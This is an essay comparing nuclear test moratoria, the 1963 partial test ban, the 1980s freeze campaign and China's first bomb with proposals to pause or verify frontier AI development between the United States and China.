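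### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The pause lasted almost three years, although no treaty required it and the negotiators could not agree on inspections. On September 1, 1961, the Soviets started testing again. Washington announced several days later that it would resume underground tests, as Dissent's *Against Nuclear Testing!* recounts.

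Many Americans wanted to go further and test in the atmosphere because they feared the Soviets had caught up or moved ahead. Saturday Review's *Atmospheric A-Testing Not in the National Interest* (1961) called this mood "counter-belligerence" and found no public evidence that the Soviets had matched American weapons. Kennedy decided to resume atmospheric tests unless Moscow accepted a ban with inspection, according to *The Politics of Nuclear Testing*, and the United States resumed them in April 1962.

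The Soviets ended the moratorium openly, so better detection would not have saved it. They had prepared a large series of tests during the pause, which gave them a head start. A pause in AI training would have the same weakness if one side could use it to gather chips and data and then resume when it chose. Verification would have to cover such preparations, or both sides would have to stay ready to resume, which would make a surprise less valuable.

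### Kennedy's speech and the test ban

On June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy spoke at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to reexamine their attitude toward the Soviet Union, announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear testing in the atmosphere. Less than three years earlier, he had campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a test ban treaty in August, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September.

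In a poll from the period, 73 percent of Americans favored a test ban agreement, 47 percent without conditions and 26 percent with them, and 17 percent opposed one. The most specific condition, given by 11 percent, was that Russia keep its word. The pollster concluded that most people wanted an agreement "only if it works", which meant inspection.

Americans had reasons to support the test ban treaty apart from Kennedy's speech. *From Activism to Apathy*, by the historian Paul Boyer, describes how radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and radioactive strontium began to appear in wheat and milk in 1959. Testing was harming Americans whatever the Soviets did, so people could support a ban out of self-interest without trusting Moscow. The missile crisis had also frightened both governments. The speech at least shows that a president could change the official message without being overwhelmed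 by the charge of weakness.

The treaty's ban was also limited to tests in the atmosphere, in the oceans and in outer space, which other countries could detect without entering Soviet territory. It allowed underground tests, and both sides carried out hundreds more. To win over the Joint Chiefs, Kennedy promised to run an active underground program and to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviets broke the agreement. The ban therefore protected people from fallout more than it slowed the arms race. An AI agreement that restricted only public releases might win support in the same way but let labs keep building stronger models in private.

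### The freeze and the fear of a Soviet advantage

By the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of long-range warheads. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze asked both governments to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On June 12, 1982, about three-quarters of a million people marched in New York for disarmament, according to Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*.

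President Reagan had rejected an immediate freeze in March. The National Academies quote him as saying that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority", which a freeze would preserve. He would support a mutual and verifiable freeze only once both sides had reduced their forces to equal levels. His defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said that agreeing to a freeze at that time would invite a nuclear attack.

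In a New York Times/CBS poll that June, 72 percent of Americans supported a freeze at existing levels, but only 30 percent would support one that gave the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength (The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982)). Recent polls on AI suggest the same pattern, in which support for caution weakens when people must accept falling behind. The pattern is clearer here because both answers come from one poll. But a Soviet advantage in warheads was probably more frightening than a Chinese advantage in AI is to most voters today, so support for caution on AI would likely fall by less than 42 points.

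People were much more willing to accept equal limits. A Gallup poll cited in Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* found that more than three-quarters favored cutting both arsenals in half. In November 1982, voters in every New Jersey county approved a ballot question calling for a mutual freeze (Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*). A day later, the conservative Heritage Foundation argued in *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) that Americans had consistently opposed agreements that left them inferior or relied on the Soviets to police themselves. The foundation opposed the freeze, but the June poll supports its first point.

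The administration also set up an interdepartmental group to counter the campaigners' influence on public opinion, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*. Reagan claimed that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders. TIME called the claim totally unsupported, but 39 percent of Americans agreed with it in a poll for the magazine. Freeze measures still won in eight states that November.

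Alarming language may even have helped the freeze campaign, because officials who stress a rival's strength also remind people how dangerous the weapons are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) ironically credited the administration with creating the conditions for a popular revolt, partly through its "bizarre rhetoric about nuclear war".

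Public support did not produce a freeze. On August 5, 1982, the House of Representatives replaced a resolution for an immediate negotiated freeze with one closer to Reagan's position, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The House passed a freeze resolution the next year, but the Senate did not. In March 1983, Reagan proposed a defense against missiles as his own answer to the fear of nuclear war, which took attention away from the campaign.

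### China's bomb as an answer to monopoly

China exploded its first atomic bomb on October 16, 1964. The Chinese Government (1964) said that day that it aimed to break "the nuclear monopoly of the nuclear powers". It said the bomb would protect the Chinese people from an American nuclear attack, and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It also called the 1963 test ban an attempt by the three existing powers to consolidate their monopoly.

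That accusation had some basis. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had already done their atmospheric tests, while China had not yet done its first. The same rules can affect countries unequally when they join at different stages. Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject an AI pacing deal for much the same reason.

President Lyndon Johnson (1964), in *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device*, said the test was no surprise and that people should not overestimate its military significance. In private, American officials had discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities, so his calm tone did not reflect how seriously the government took the threat. Reassuring the public was easier for Johnson than it had been for Eisenhower after Sputnik, because the Chinese were far behind and Johnson's administration had prepared Americans for the news.

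China's bomb later became part of a larger story, "Two Bombs, One Satellite". "Two bombs" usually refers to nuclear weapons, including the hydrogen bomb China tested in 1967, and guided missiles. The satellite went into orbit in 1970. In 1999 the government gave medals to 23 scientists for this work and presented it as a triumph of self-reliance under foreign pressure.

China did lose foreign help with its weapons programs. The Soviet Union had promised it a sample atomic bomb but withdrew the offer in 1959 and recalled its technical advisers the next year. The United States had also helped the missile program by mistake. It stripped the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of his security clearance during the anti-Communist campaigns of the 1950s, held him for five years and then let him go to China, where he led much of the work.

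But the official story leaves out how much help China received first. Soviet engineers trained Chinese specialists, supplied an early missile and helped build a uranium enrichment plant. In 1955, Chinese leaders decided to build a bomb while Moscow was still helping and after American officials had threatened China with nuclear weapons, so foreign threats explain the start of the program better than the denial of foreign help does. That denial made the work harder, and Chinese officials later drew a lesson from it that they could apply to chips.

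### What carries over to AI

Governments could restrain nuclear testing without asking any company to give up a product. The General Advisory Committee found no known or foreseen nonmilitary use for the hydrogen bomb, and the laboratories that designed it did not depend on sales. AI labs do depend on sales, so an agreement between governments would also have to bind competing American companies.

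Private development also makes it easier to dissent openly. Rotblat had to hide his reasons for leaving, and Oppenheimer's committee gave its advice in secret, whereas employees of AI labs can resign publicly and sign statements. Most of them do not need a security clearance. They may lose some of that freedom as governments treat frontier models as strategic assets.

Verification is harder for AI. An atmospheric test spreads radioactive material that other countries can collect, but a developer can train a model in an ordinary data center. Outsiders may be able to see the building and estimate its power use without learning what the model can do. Fermi and Rabi's plan depended on testing, which no bomb builder could skip or easily hide. The nearest equivalent in AI is a very large training run, yet labs can also improve models with better methods and many smaller runs. Monitoring does not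 have to be perfect, however. In the freeze debate, the Federation of American Scientists (1982) pointed out that even uncertain verification could discourage cheating, because Soviet planners did not know everything American intelligence could detect.

Nuclear history gives mixed support to Anthropic's view that a large American lead would help talks with China. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. It accepted the test ban in 1963, when it was still behind but had enough weapons to do terrible damage. A country that is behind may be more willing to sign an agreement once it no longer fears that the agreement will leave it helpless.

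These cases are also a biased sample. People remember the hydrogen bomb and the missile gap because they were dramatic, and the American archives are much more open than the Soviet or Chinese ones. Sweden worked toward a nuclear weapon for years and abandoned the effort in the 1960s, but writers on AI races seldom mention it. A fairer test would be to list every country that seriously considered a bomb, then compare what its officials said about rivals with whether it built one. Even that list would miss the scientists and officials who considered restraint but never wrote about it.
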